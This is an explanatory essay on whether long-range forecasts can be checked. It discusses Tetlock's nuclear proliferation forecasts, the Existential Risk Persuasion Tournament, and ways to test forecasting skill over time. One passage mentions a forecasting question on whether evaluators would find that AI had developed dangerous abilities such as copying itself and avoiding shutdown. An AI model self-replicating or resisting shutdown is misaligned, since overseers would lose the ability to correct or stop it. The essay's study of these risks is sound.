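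Tetlock had collected some forecasts without these faults. In 1988 and 1997, a few participants in the study of experts gave probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of these could be checked in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked or published on the subject, and compared them with well-educated non-experts. They also scored two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that gave every question the same probability of change, equal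 to how often change actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and period | Experts | Non-experts | Actual frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
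| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

(These are average Brier scores.)

The proliferation experts were more accurate than the non-experts at every range. On the 25-year questions, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to the rest, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. Border experts had no advantage at any range, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on border questions as on proliferation questions.

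After five years, the proliferation experts had scored no better than they would have by always predicting no change. Their advantage became clear only at ten years, after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Tetlock and colleagues report a highly significant expert advantage on nuclear weapons, based on 126 comparisons. The effective sample is much smaller, because the comparisons are 42 questions at three time ranges and most of the countries appear in both years. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Judging from the study's averages and standard deviations, these three account for about half of the experts' lead on the 25-year questions. The study also compares groups, so it does not measure how well one person's five-year score predicts the same person's 25-year score.

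The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a chance of doing well, so the results may not apply to faster-moving ones. They also had people forecast at a rate of about one country a minute, on a scale that allowed nothing between 0% and 10%. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero.

The data can also be used to check whether forecasters raise their probabilities correctly for longer periods, which one-year questions do not test. If a country has a 10% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in five years and the risk stays constant, the chance over 25 years is 41%. Forecasters' 10- and 25-year answers differed from the figures implied by their own five-year answers by eight percentage points on average. Those who gave 10% or more for five years usually gave too low a figure for 25 years.

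The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts gave this a 5% chance within ten years and 11% within 25, while non-experts gave it 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. Had a nuclear war begun before 2007, their Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. A single outcome can't show which group had the better probabilities.

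For longer periods, the two groups' forecasts were so close that it would hardly matter which group was better. Experts gave a 29% chance of nuclear use within 50 years and 40% within 100, while non-experts gave 30% and 42%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Some questions would resolve within a few years and others not until 2100. Participants earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

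The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the distant future. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. There was reason to believe each group, since the experts knew the subjects and the superforecasters had records of accuracy, though on questions of up to about two years.

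By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a normal distribution, a gap of that size separates the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

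Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The same difficulty arose in the five-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation, where the experts also tied with the no-change rule. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

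Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the results AI systems actually achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

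If the four questions were independent, the results would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast AI was improving. If they amount to one piece of evidence, the ratio is only between two and four.

Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, whereas superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

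In these examples the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. A different mix of AI and climate questions might have put either group ahead, so the near-tie depends partly on which questions happened to resolve first.

### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, short-run accuracy gives no reason to trust the more worried participants over the less worried ones, or vice versa.

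A modest link could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If the scores had a reliability of 0.4 and the true correlation between skill and beliefs were 0.25, the expected correlation in the data would be 0.25 × √0.4, or about 0.16. Even with all 169 people included, the margin of error is about 0.15, so the study would have only about an even chance of detecting the link. Reliability may well have been low, since participants were already a selected group and some questions overlapped.

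Short-range accuracy can be correlated with long-range accuracy even if it is uncorrelated with long-range beliefs. Suppose the best obtainable probability of some disaster by 2100 is 5%. All the good short-range forecasters say 5%, while half of the bad ones say 1% and the other half say 9%. Both groups average 5%, so short-range accuracy and belief have no correlation, even though the good short-range forecasters are also the better long-range ones. There could also be no correlation if skill did not transfer at all.

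A clear correlation would also have been hard to interpret. If the most accurate people had given the lowest risks, it might have been because they generally predict that nothing will happen. That habit improves accuracy on short questions but gives us little information about a risk that builds up over 75 years.

People who disagree about 2100 may agree about the next few years. The tournament's report found that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators, so near-term outcomes can do little to show which group is more accurate.

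### Testing skill in steps

An organiser can test directly whether accuracy on short questions predicts accuracy on long ones by asking the same people, on the same day, questions that resolve in one, three and eight years. After three years, the organiser can see whether the best forecasters on the one-year questions also did best on the three-year ones. The organiser can then publish a prediction of who will do best on the eight-year questions and check it five years later.

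The questions at each stage should concern different events, because one early event could otherwise settle all three and make skill appear more stable than it is. There must also be enough questions at every stage. Both scores now contain luck, so the earlier correction for noise has to use both reliabilities:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

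An observed correlation of 0.3 between scores with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 implies a true correlation of about 0.55.

Skill on one-year questions may be only weakly related to skill on eight-year questions, even if each is strongly related to skill on three-year questions. Suppose true skill has a correlation of 0.6 between one and three years, and also between three and eight. If one-year skill is related to eight-year skill only through three-year skill, the correlation between them is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. The organiser therefore has to measure the correlation between one and eight years directly, as well as the two intermediate correlations.

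The tournament on existential risk has a similar design. The institute plans to compare the same people's accuracy on questions resolving around 2024, 2030 and 2050, or roughly 2, 8 and 28 years after they answered.

One can also link the forecasts themselves. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* suggests asking an AI model, at each of several dates, to predict what it will say at the next, and rewarding each prediction when that next date arrives. Each step is short, but the method is meant to get honest long-range forecasts from a model motivated only by quick rewards, not to test whether short-range accuracy shows long-range skill. The forecasts can agree with one another and all be wrong, and the error can go undetected until an outcome tests the last one.

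### Choosing near-term questions that matter later

A judge can look for early events that would change a particular long-range forecast, rather than measure general skill. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 project with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The eleven concerned participants gave a median probability of 25%, and the eleven sceptics gave a median of 0.10%. Over eight weeks, the participants looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds the most.

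To measure a question's value, a forecaster estimates the probability of the near-term event and the long-term risk if it does or doesn't happen. The two risks, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the current forecast of long-term risk. In one of the institute's illustrations, a concerned person starts with a long-term risk of 25% and gives the near-term event a 20% chance. The risk would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, and 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

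If both sides of a disagreement give the near-term event the same probability, they cannot expect its outcome to bring them closer on average, because neither side's forecast can change on average. They can expect it to do so only if they disagree about the event's probability, as in this invented example.

| | Concerned | Sceptical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the near-term event | 60% | 20% | |
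| Long-term risk now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Long-term risk if it happens | 30% | 3% | 27 points |
| Long-term risk if it does not | 17.5% | 0.5% | 17 points |

A neutral judge who gives the event a 40% chance would expect a gap of 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 17 = 21 points, three points smaller than the current gap.

The best real question did less than this. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the pair of participants the institute used to measure it, the question would be expected to narrow a 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%. By the end of the project, the concerned group's median had fallen to 20% and the sceptics' had risen to 0.12%, but many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons unrelated to the arguments they had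 heard.

Much of the disagreement was about dates too distant for near-term questions to test. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were fairly similar, at 40% and 30%.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a related method, also tested on AI risk, in which experts build simplified networks of linked questions. Experts can use such questions to see which early events would matter, but the size of each update is itself a forecast, so a person who misjudges how much an event in 2030 should change a forecast for 2100 will update by the wrong amount when it happens.

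### What the 2030 results can settle

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The questions cover global temperature, energy technology, public health emergencies, the use of nuclear weapons and the economic effects of AI. The results will show whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight, and whether the best eight-year forecasters hold different views about 2100.

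Some of these questions can be much more informative if the answer is yes than if it is no. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would be nine times as probable under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. A "no" would be only 1.09 times as probable under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts', so it would barely count in the superforecasters' favour.

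Most questions from the project with 22 participants also resolve in 2030. Their results will test forecasts made about seven years ahead, while the disputed forecasts extend about 77 years, to 2100. The institute leaves open how far anyone should then trust the more accurate side's forecasts for 2100.
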